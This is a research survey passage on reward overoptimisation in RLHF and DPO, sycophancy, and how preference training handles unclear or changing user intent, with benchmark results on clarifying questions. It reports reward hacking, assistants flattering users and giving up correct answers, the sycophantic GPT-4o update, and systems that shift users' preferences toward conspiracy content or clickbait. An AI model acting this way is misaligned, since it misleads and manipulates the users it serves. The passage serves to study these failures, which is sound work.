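DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its performance also rises and then falls with further optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes on Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Under all three objectives, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. At low $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the reference model, the 6.9-billion-parameter models were often at their best after training on a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline, as we might expect from an objective with a fixed target for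 the margin.

The PPO formula fitted these win rates well, but the best-of-n form, a quadratic in $d$, fitted them about equally well. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the curve is hump-shaped than that it follows any particular formula.

This happens because the DPO loss lets probability move to responses that nobody compared, which is also why a preferred response can become less likely. In RLHF, a reward model would at least have to score such a response highly before the policy learned it.

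As in He and colleagues' dialogue experiments, accuracy at predicting preferences did not signal the decline. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between that accuracy and the quality of the DPO models' summaries.

### Longer answers

The best-documented error that optimisation exploits is a learned reward's preference for longer responses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three tasks. On WebGPT, a set of questions requiring long answers, the average response grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared responses of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. On the other two tasks, 27% remained for dialogue and 53% for technical questions, where responses were already close to the length limit.

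Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded only closeness to a longer target length. On WebGPT, a panel of simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers over the supervised model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. Any preference for length among the annotators can't fully explain this result, because picking the longest of eight supervised responses produced even longer answers but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty stopped the policy from padding its answers with repetition and so pushed it towards more descriptive text.

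Labellers' preference for longer responses can be slight. In the human data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* examines, chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Reward models can magnify this preference. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT pairs by length, the reward model's correlation with length disappeared, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, so it had apparently learned little besides length.

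Newer reward models depend less on length, and some favour shorter responses. *PIKA* (2025) reports that a recent model chose the longest of five responses for 30.8% of prompts, against 20% by chance. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older model picked the correct solution to a school mathematics problem 84% of the time when it was wordy and 50% when it was concise. Four newer models all did better with concise solutions, one by 25 percentage points. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that at least three of five AI judges favoured padded answers, while Claude slightly disfavoured them.

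### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user asked whether it was sure.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human comparisons reward agreeing with the user's beliefs. It used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF by 23 features, then used those features to predict which response people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People were also more likely to choose truthful responses.

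They also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 popular misconceptions. It preferred a sycophantic reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had selected the most convincing of 4,096 attempts at each sycophantic reply. Optimising Claude 2 with reinforcement learning had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began.

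Agreement is often correct, which complicates such evidence. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore judged whether each user's claim was valid. They subtracted how often the preferred response was less agreeable from how often it was more agreeable:

| Dataset | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +3.4 |
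| Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses to their own prompts | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, with annotators from five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

So people do not generally prefer flattery, but some groups reward it in the cases where it does most harm.

Training can amplify even a weak preference. Suppose the reference model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and labellers prefer endorsement to correction 55% of the time. The reward gap is only 0.20. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of endorsement by 7.4 and endorses the belief 65% of the time.

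*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that agreement increases exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of $\exp(r/\beta)$ than correcting ones. Public reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a false belief. Best-of-n sampling made the model more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest. The paper also conjectures that the bias is stronger when the person judging a response wrote the prompt, since that person may share the misconception. The Chatbot Arena result fits this, though the datasets differ in other ways too.

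### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

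The checks before release did not stop the update. Offline evaluations looked good, but none used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good.

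### How well the remedies work

The standard protection is to limit KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the score at a given KL divergence. They warn that this may depend on their settings. Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty's weight, which cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the simulated annotators preferred these answers to ordinary PPO's only 45% of the time.

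A KL limit also gives little protection against reward errors that the policy can exploit while staying close to the reference model. In the example above, raising endorsement from 20% to 65% takes a divergence of only 0.48 nats. Early stopping has a different weakness, because developers need a measure of quality other than the reward to know when to stop.

Another approach is to train a group of reward models and trust a score only where they agree. This helps with errors that differ from one model to the next, but models trained on the same comparisons can share a bias towards longer answers or answers that agree with the user. Aouad and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which such groups reduced overoptimisation. According to the title of one, they "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

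Fresh labels address the cause more directly, because people judge what the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. In the table's example, four rounds would raise the gain at 25 nats from 0.98 to 4.44. They did not test this, and the formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay constant across rounds and that distances add up. New labels can't remove a bias that the people giving them still have. For example, thumbs-up ratings come from current users of current models, yet they probably made GPT-4o worse.

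Developers can instead penalise a known error, but the policy may then exploit a different one. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues added a length penalty while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither of these side effects occurred without the penalty. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement but do not test it. It could have similar side effects, and it needs an agreement detector that the policy cannot fool.

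Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it. They prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can't show which happened, even if the testers know the true reward. Developers have to optimise a policy against the corrected reward and then check its responses for accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy together.

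## Where do these methods take the user's intent as given?

Overoptimisation happens because a learned reward measures people's approval inaccurately. Another criticism would apply even if the reward model predicted every labeller perfectly. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) argues that instruction-tuned models tend to treat a user's intent as "pre-specified, coherent, and stable" even when it isn't. The paper says that machine learning usually treats intent as "latent but stable", as if users knew exactly what they wanted and had only failed to say it clearly.

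The criticism combines four assumptions that can fail separately:

- **Completeness.** The prompt states everything the assistant needs to know.
- **Existence.** If the prompt leaves something out, the user still has a definite wish about it.
- **Stability.** The wish stays the same throughout the conversation.
- **Independence.** The assistant's responses do not change the wish.

Suppose an applicant asks for a cover letter without saying what to stress. If they already want to stress their teaching, only completeness fails. If they have not thought about what to stress, existence fails too. Stability fails if they switch from teaching to research halfway through. Independence fails if they switch because the assistant's draft made research sound more impressive.

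### Labellers reading other people's prompts

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI treated InstructGPT's prompts as possibly incomplete. They asked labellers to infer what the writer of each prompt intended, and to skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. The instructions for the final evaluations defined a helpful response as one that answers the question users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". If an instruction was too confusing, the response should ask for clarification. It should also avoid inventing context. For example, a polite reply to an email should not make up that the user can't come this time but is free next weekend.

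Jo and colleagues accept that instruction-tuning datasets try to capture implicit intent. But the implicit intentions that Ouyang and colleagues list are mostly general standards, such as being truthful and avoiding bias and harm. A developer can apply these to every user, but they don't cover individual differences, such as what each job applicant wants to stress in a cover letter. The instructions to labellers also recommend clarification only for confusing requests. "Write a cover letter for this job" is clear but doesn't include what the applicant wants to stress, and a labeller could reasonably decide that a good generic letter satisfies it.

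Many requests leave out information. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. About 24% lacked something important enough to make a good answer difficult, 58% lacked something less important, and 18% gave enough information.

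InstructGPT's labellers had little besides the prompt from which to infer what a user wanted. They could not see where a response would be used, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller's reading might differ from what the user intended. At first, labellers also judged whether each response was potentially harmful, but the researchers stopped this because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Judging whether a response suits an unknown user can require similar speculation, yet labellers' preferences remained the main measure of quality.

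Preparing the data also removed some evidence of unclear intent. Prompts that labellers skipped had no labels. The interface encouraged labellers to mark responses of similar quality as tied, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the ties when they trained the reward model. If a labeller tied the letter and the question because they seemed to suit two equally plausible readings, that judgement had no effect on the reward.

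In supervised fine-tuning, a demonstration is usually one response based on one reading of the prompt, with no record that another reading was possible. The model therefore learns to ask clarifying questions only about as often as the labellers did on similar prompts.

### When labellers read a prompt differently

A 75% preference for the finished letter could come from labellers who are inconsistent, who have different tastes, or who agree about which response suits which applicant but guess differently about what this applicant wants. The fitted reward would be the same in all three cases.

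Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information hidden context. It is anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. If $z$ is a labeller's reading of the request, the comparisons reveal only an average over readings:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, z)$$

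Here $p(z \mid x)$ is the share of labellers who adopt reading $z$. The fitted reward again ranks responses by their Borda scores, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved, but the votes are now guesses about what one person wants. The guesses may also be wrong on average. If 75% of labellers assume the applicant wants a finished letter, the reward will favour the letter even if only 40% of the people who send this prompt want one.

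*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why labellers disagree, using two datasets with several labels for each pair of responses. Labellers disagreed substantially on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and found that an underspecified task was a cause in 20% of those from MultiPref and 22% of those from HelpSteer2. For example, when a prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one response described the server's qualities and the other imitated its command line.

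Multiplying these figures suggests that underspecified tasks contributed to disagreement on about 8% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2. These percentages probably understate how often labellers misjudge intent, because labellers may agree by making the same wrong guess. They disagreed most often about how much detail a response should contain, which users often don't specify either.

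The Bradley–Terry model can represent a divided vote, but developers often reduce several labels to a majority vote, so a three-to-one split looks the same as four to none. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models, even when trained on every individual label, gave similar reward gaps to pairs that divided labellers and pairs on which they agreed.

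Both papers propose reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. Zhang and colleagues' version was better at distinguishing pairs of responses that people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A wide spread of scores could mean that a prompt needs a clarifying question, or only that people have different tastes.

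Another option is to let the person who wrote the prompt choose the response. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced HH-RLHF, describes crowdworkers who talked with the model and picked the more helpful of two responses, so they did not have to guess what somebody else meant. However, a worker who invents a task for pay may have only a vague idea of a good result.

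### What a labeller's judgement is for

How a developer should handle these disagreements depends on what the labels are supposed to represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labellers. Under the extension model, they apply the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. Under the evidence model, they provide independent information about a fact or about a community's views. Under the authority model, they represent the wider public and have some right to decide how the system should behave.

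Applied to ambiguous prompts, the roles have different consequences:

| Role | What a labeller should do | What disagreement suggests | Who can correct the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | follow the developer's policy on when to guess and when to ask | the policy is unclear, or someone misapplied it | the developer |
| Evidence | estimate what the writer of the prompt meant | the prompt supports several readings | the user, who has the best evidence |
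| Authority | help decide how assistants should handle unclear requests in general | people want different policies | the representative group |

A developer cannot use the authority model to find out what a particular applicant meant. A representative group could legitimately decide that assistants should ask before writing personal documents, but its members would have no special standing to say which of an applicant's achievements matters most.

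Coyne classifies InstructGPT under extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured labellers who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Coyne places the Anthropic paper under evidence because its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" for themselves. The original DPO paper fits all three roles because it takes the preference data as given.

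InstructGPT's case is complicated because the developers wanted labellers to work out what users meant. Coyne allows for this kind of nesting, but says developers should then choose labellers for their ability to track users' intent. Selecting people who agree with the researchers achieves this only if the researchers are good at reading that intent. For borderline cases, the evaluation instructions also told labellers to consider which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which replaces the user's preference with the labeller's.

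Coyne warns that if instructions don't make the labeller's role clear, some labels will reflect company policy and others the labeller's own standards. This may partly explain the low agreement in many datasets. Coyne mainly recommends dividing labelling into separate dimensions and choosing the right role for each. Whether a prompt needs a clarifying question could be one such dimension.

### Whether there is a preference to find

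Rafailov and colleagues assume that people's choices come from "some latent reward model", but the calculation doesn't require everyone to have a definite preference waiting to be measured. When labellers compare two responses, any split short of unanimity corresponds exactly to some difference in reward, whether they had firm opinions, formed them on the spot or chose at random.

Random choices between responses do little harm in principle, because they split evenly and leave the reference model's odds unchanged. But people without a real preference may still lean the same way, perhaps towards whichever response appears first.

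Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that this is a serious problem for judgements about values. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when one study found that people's answers to the same political question often changed almost at random over several months. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from two datasets of human feedback, the majority's judgement about harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

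Harm is an especially contested subject, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their evidence is also about labellers, not users. A labeller can have a firm opinion about what an applicant wants when the applicant hasn't decided, and choosing between two responses doesn't record that possibility. Training can therefore compute a score from these choices whether or not the user had an intent, but interpreting that score as what the user wanted assumes they had one.

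### When the user changes their mind

The standard description of the data also seems to leave no room for preferences to change. Rafailov and colleagues assume a "static dataset of comparisons", and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual method as treating disagreement as noise around a fixed latent preference.

A fixed reward function can still allow for a user's wishes to change, because the reward $r(x,y)$ depends on the whole prompt $x$, which can include the earlier conversation. For example, the function can score a long letter highest after an applicant's original request, then favour a short one once the applicant adds "make it half as long". InstructGPT had some exposure to such requests, since 8.4% of its customers' prompts were chat and 6.6% asked for text to be rewritten.

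InstructGPT's dataset may have contained few examples of people revising a request. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicate prompts by checking for long shared openings. Successive turns of a conversation and versions of a request that differ only at the end both share an opening, so this step probably removed many revisions.

A change of intent that nobody writes down is hidden context, and the reward cannot reflect it. If the applicant privately decides to stress research instead of teaching and then types only "continue", the same text could have come from someone who still wants to stress teaching.

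People may also change their opinion of a response after the conversation. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that feedback collected during an interaction can be misleading when the consequences come later. An applicant might love a letter at first but think less of it after ten rejections. This limitation comes from when developers collect labels, since they could collect them after the consequences are known and train on them with the same loss.

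Newer personalisation methods relax the assumption without dropping it. *UPSHIFT* (November 2026) learns from the messages a user sends after each response. It acknowledges that a user's goals may change, but relies on the hypothesis that averaging many messages will reveal a stable part of what that user likes.

### Where the reward stops

A standard comparison judges only the next response, and InstructGPT's training episodes ended there too. Herlihy and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from labellers misreading users' goals. Let $g$ be the user's goal and $u_1, u_2, \dots$ the user's replies. Standard RLHF maximises the average of the first utility below, while a good conversation should maximise the second:

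$$U(g, x, y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad U(g, x, y_1, u_1, y_2, u_2, \dots)$$

In the first, the goals are also the ones that labellers imagine, which may differ from those of real users.

Suppose half of applicants want to stress teaching and half want to stress research. A letter is worth 1 with the right emphasis and 0.2 with the wrong one, so guessing is worth 0.6 on average. Asking first leads to the right letter, but subtracting 0.1 for the user's effort leaves a value of 0.9. A labeller who sees only the next response compares a usable letter with a question that has produced nothing yet, and could easily prefer the letter.

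This can happen even if the labeller understands that the prompt is incomplete. Labellers can credit a clarifying question for the letter it would lead to, but they have to imagine both the user's reply and the letter. Judging whole conversations would not help much either if labellers still misjudged what users wanted.

Herlihy and colleagues' version no longer assumes that the prompt is complete, but it still assumes that each user has one goal that exists before the conversation and doesn't change during it.

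### When the assistant changes what the user wants

In single-response training, the prompts come from a fixed dataset, so the policy cannot influence the next request. Rewarding whole conversations lets it influence later requests. The policy can then earn more reward by asking the user questions, but it may also earn more by changing the user.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model people whose preferences can change, partly because of what the AI does. In one example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially values exposure at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a believer, and he then values each further one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them scores higher by influencing him if the interaction lasts three or more steps. Bob's original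 preferences favour never showing him such content, and his new ones favour always showing it, so no policy is best by both standards.

A short horizon does not reliably prevent this. In another of their examples, clickbait gets a high immediate reward but makes users lose trust in later recommendations, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses it and one that plans further does not. Carroll and colleagues also liken standard RLHF to an objective that uses the person's preferences at the end of the interaction, since labellers judge a response after reading it. Under that objective, influencing Bob is rewarded even in a single step. In InstructGPT's training, a response could influence the labeller's judgement, whereas in training on thumbs-up ratings it could influence the user's.

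*Constructive Alignment* (2026) states that if success means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that respects their choices can score the same as one that shapes what they want. Carroll and colleagues add that including the person's changing state in the model does not solve this, because someone must still decide which state's judgement should count.

### What the mathematics requires

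The formulas for RLHF and DPO need a scoring rule that stays fixed and depends only on recorded information. They do not need every assumption in the criticism:

| Assumption | Main source | Can developers drop it and keep the same kind of objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | labellers' guesses, and a reward that stops after one response | yes, with better information about users' goals and a reward for the whole conversation |
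| Existence | interpreting every choice as a preference | yes, but the score then no longer shows what the user wanted |
| Stability | few examples of revised requests | yes, if the change appears in the text |
| Independence | a fixed rule that judges people's wishes without asking how they arose | only by choosing which of the user's changing preferences should count |

The criticism is therefore strongest on independence, where more data or a longer horizon would not be enough. On completeness, it applies mainly to how developers have usually collected comparisons.

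The fixed rule also has a drawback when the user's objective is uncertain. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that RLHF is beneficial if the objective in use is stable and matches the training reward. If the objective varies, training towards one reward loses what the paper calls option value, because the model becomes less likely to produce responses that would suit other objectives. In the cover-letter example, the optimal policy with a small $\beta$ almost never asks the question, even if an applicant would have preferred it. The paper measures this loss against an ideal system that keeps a wide range of responses and chooses among them after learning the user's objective, which a real assistant would first have to find out.

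## Do models trained this way guess when they should ask?

The optimal policy may almost never ask a question, but real training does not reach it, so we cannot infer from the theory how often actual assistants guess. Researchers have measured this by comparing models' replies with people's, and by giving models requests that are incomplete or change during the conversation.

### Fewer questions than people ask

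People often check that they have understood each other before going further, which linguists call grounding. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) counted three ways of doing this. A clarification checks what the other person meant, a follow-up asks for more information, and an acknowledgement only signals understanding, as in "I see". In one example, a student learning English describes being the leader of the class, "like the president or mayor", and the teacher asks whether that means head girl. GPT-3.5, given the same conversation, replied that being the leader is a big responsibility.

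The researchers took 100 human conversations from each of three settings: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. At each of the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the human conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then classified the messages. On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain one of the three acts. The rates reported for each setting vary a lot and imply a slightly smaller average, about 73%. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-ups almost as often as the teachers did (11.6% of messages against 12.0%). It never asked for clarification in the other two settings, though people rarely did either (3.1% of the supporters' messages and 0.3% of the persuaders').

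A model that asks often may still ask at the wrong moments. Shaikh and colleagues measured whether the model and the person used the same act at the same point, using Cohen's kappa. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement. GPT-3.5 averaged about 11 for follow-ups and acknowledgements and almost 0 for clarifications. Pairs of counsellors who independently continued the same support conversations didn't agree perfectly either. They scored 36 for follow-ups, 29 for acknowledgements and 48 for clarifications, though the clarification score rests on only four examples.

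GPT-3.5 asked more follow-up questions when a prompt told it to use all three acts but not to overuse them. In support conversations, its follow-up rate rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, well above the human rate of 27.9%, and its timing score for follow-ups rose from 12 to 26. But clarifications still made up only 1.2% of its messages, and their timing was slightly worse than chance.

### What preference training changed

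To look for a cause, Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open base model, on UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, and then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback. They saved ten copies during each stage and ran the emotional-support test on every copy. They also tested Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human feedback with DPO or PPO. The last column gives the timing scores for follow-ups, acknowledgements and clarifications, in that order.

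| Source of messages | Follow-ups (%) | Acknowledgements (%) | Clarifications (%) | Agreement with human timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 | 36 / 30 / 48 |
| Mistral, SFT | 20.0 | 12.1 | 0.5 | 18 / 27 / 12 |
| Mistral, SFT and DPO | 16.0 | 19.1 | 0.9 | 15 / 19 / 10 |
| Llama, base model | 15.6 | 15.3 | 3.0 | 18 / 23 / 14 |
| Llama, SFT | 15.2 | 16.7 | 2.2 | 19 / 29 / 14 |
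| Llama, SFT and DPO | 11.2 | 16.1 | 2.1 | 12 / 18 / 5 |
| Llama, SFT and PPO | 12.1 | 14.1 | 2.6 | 13 / 20 / 7 |

Preference training reduced follow-ups in all three comparisons with the SFT models. But acknowledgements became more common in Mistral after DPO, and clarifications became slightly more common in Mistral after DPO and in Llama after PPO. Clarifications are so rare that the change in Mistral is only a handful of messages.

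Agreement with human timing fell for every act in every comparison. Most of these differences are small compared with their margins of error, but among the Mistral copies, more DPO was associated with worse timing for all three acts (correlations between −0.70 and −0.89). More SFT made no clear difference to timing. The ten copies come from a single training run, so they are not ten independent tests.

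The table also shows that preference training can't account for the whole gap. After DPO, the Llama model's rate of follow-up questions was 16.7 percentage points below people's, but the base model's rate was already 12.3 points below. A base model may not continue a support conversation the way a trained supporter would.

The preference data may explain the further fall. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. Optimisation could greatly magnify this difference. If the presence of a question were the only relevant feature, then by Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO's optimum, with $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that asked questions in 15% of its responses would end up asking them in about 0.6%. Mistral's follow-ups fell much less, perhaps because a question suits some conversations better than others and the training run was short.

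The count includes every question in a response, even a closing offer of more help, so it doesn't show that the labels penalised useful clarification. The Llama models learned from human labels instead of AI-generated ones and still asked fewer follow-ups.

Emotional support is an unusual test for an assistant, since a good supporter may ask questions just to keep someone talking. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites some evidence from ordinary use, a later study of chat logs by Shaikh and others that found people 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions.

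### Answering before the request is complete

Laban and colleagues tested what happens when a user gives a request in pieces. They took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into short statements. One original problem is to work out how long Jay will take to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives his hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in separate messages.

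GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, revealing at most one piece per turn and choosing the piece that best fitted the conversation. The researchers ran 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, with ten attempts at each instruction in each format. They did not warn the models that the requests would be incomplete.

Average performance fell from about 90% with the complete instruction to 65% with the split one. Every model did worse on every task. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on arithmetic and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. Models that received all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list, kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting had not damaged the instructions.

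Laban and colleagues used the repeated attempts to separate lost ability from lost reliability. They defined aptitude as the 90th-percentile score on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by an average of 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. With those changes, a model that had scored 95 on its good attempts and 70 on its bad ones would score about 80 and 27. Models could often still solve the problem, but success depended much more on chance.

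The researchers traced this to models proposing full solutions too early. The models had to invent the missing details, and they kept relying on their earlier answers even after the user had supplied the real ones. Long responses made this worse because they contained more assumptions. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated about as much as the others. Even with the randomness of the output at its lowest setting, a gap of around 30 points remained between good and bad attempts.

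This is evidence that models guess, but only indirect evidence about whether they ask when they should. The simulated user would eventually supply every piece whether or not the model asked for it, so a model could succeed by waiting. A model that responded to the final piece with another question would fail, because the conversation ended there. Much of the drop in performance came from models keeping a guess after the user had supplied the missing information. When the user repeated all the earlier pieces at every turn, GPT-4o improved only from 59.1% to 65.3%, compared with 93.0% when given complete instructions.

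In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into only two pieces was enough to make the results unreliable, so the problem isn't limited to requests split into as many pieces as possible, which may seem artificial. Document translation showed no such loss. A model can translate each new passage without revising its earlier work, whereas one new fact can change the whole answer to a word problem.

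### When the request changes

Users in the split-instruction test always wanted the same thing from the start. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) added changes of intent. They built each conversation backwards from an existing benchmark problem, so that the user's last message completed the original request and the benchmark's own checker could mark the final answer. Three kinds of change could come before it:

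- **Reveal.** The user adds a detail, such as wanting the cover letter to stress teaching.
- **Revision.** The user replaces a detail, perhaps asking for research instead of teaching.
- **Task switch.** The user moves to a related task that shares some details, such as an email to the recruiter.

The main test used each change twice, giving seven user messages in all. The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy.

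| Changes during the conversation | Grade-school mathematics (%) | Database queries (%) | Web research (%) | Software tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, single complete request | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two task switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

All nine models lost between 16 and 22 percentage points in mathematics, where they had been nearly perfect. The software results varied much more. GPT-5.5 lost six points (three tasks out of 50), Gemini 3.1 Pro lost two and DeepSeek V3.2 lost none. Three models fell to zero, but at least one of them, GPT-5.1, did so because it reached its limit of 100 tool calls per turn. That is still a failure for an agent, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model misunderstood what the user wanted.

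GPT-5.5 handled reveals and revisions in mathematics well. This looks like progress since the split-instruction study, though the newer test may be easier because it contains fewer reveals. In mathematics and database queries, task switches caused most of the drop in score. In web research, however, the score was lower with reveals alone than with all the changes together.

Longer conversations could also have caused the losses, so Tack and colleagues ran a control with GPT-5.1 on the mathematics problems. Accuracy was 87.0% in a four-message conversation with one change of each kind, 87.5% when three messages repeating earlier ones were added, and 82.0% in a seven-message conversation with six changes. The extra turns therefore lowered accuracy only when they changed the user's intent. But the control covers one model and one subject, and repeated messages may help by restating the request,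 which could hide some of the harm from length.

Some failures came from losing track of the task. When asked to state the user's current intent, GPT-5.1 was right 96% of the time after two revisions but 82% after two task switches. On database queries with task switches, reminding GPT-5.5 of the exact current request at every turn raised its accuracy from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with a single request.

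Here, too, a model gained nothing by asking questions. In most of the tests, the user's messages followed a fixed script, and every change in what the user wanted appeared in the text. These scores therefore measure whether a model can follow a user who explains each change.

### When questions have a cost

Drift-Bench++ directly tests how agents ask questions. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, built it from simulated online shopping and from customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The user's opening request contains a fault, such as a missing requirement or a false assumption. The agent can ask questions, but each one uses up some of the user's limited patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more. The user may also change their mind without saying so, sometimes because the agent's question made them reconsider.

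The researchers compared agents that could not ask questions with agents that asked whenever the request seemed insufficient. These are the average scores for DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Task | Changing intent, no questions (%) | Changing intent, questions (%) | Fixed intent, no questions (%) | Fixed intent, questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 52.5 | 54.8 | 61.6 | 62.5 |
| Shop customer service | 49.9 | 67.6 | 73.4 | 86.9 |
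| Airline customer service | 46.6 | 55.3 | 56.9 | 62.5 |

Asking questions helped all five models on all three kinds of task. It added 7 to 20 points to GPT-5.5's score when intent could change. Asking helped more as requests got worse. With four faults in each airline request, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 6.8% without questions and 46.5% with them.

Even when agents could ask questions, they often failed to find out everything the user wanted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro discovered all the unstated requirements in only 34% of shopping tasks and 42% of shop customer-service tasks. In shopping, 69% of GPT-5.5's questions concerned a requirement it didn't yet know, but it discovered all the requirements only 20% of the time. Agents also kept pursuing goals the user had abandoned. In shop customer service, 72% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's checked failures after the user's goal changed would have satisfied what the user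 wanted just before the change.

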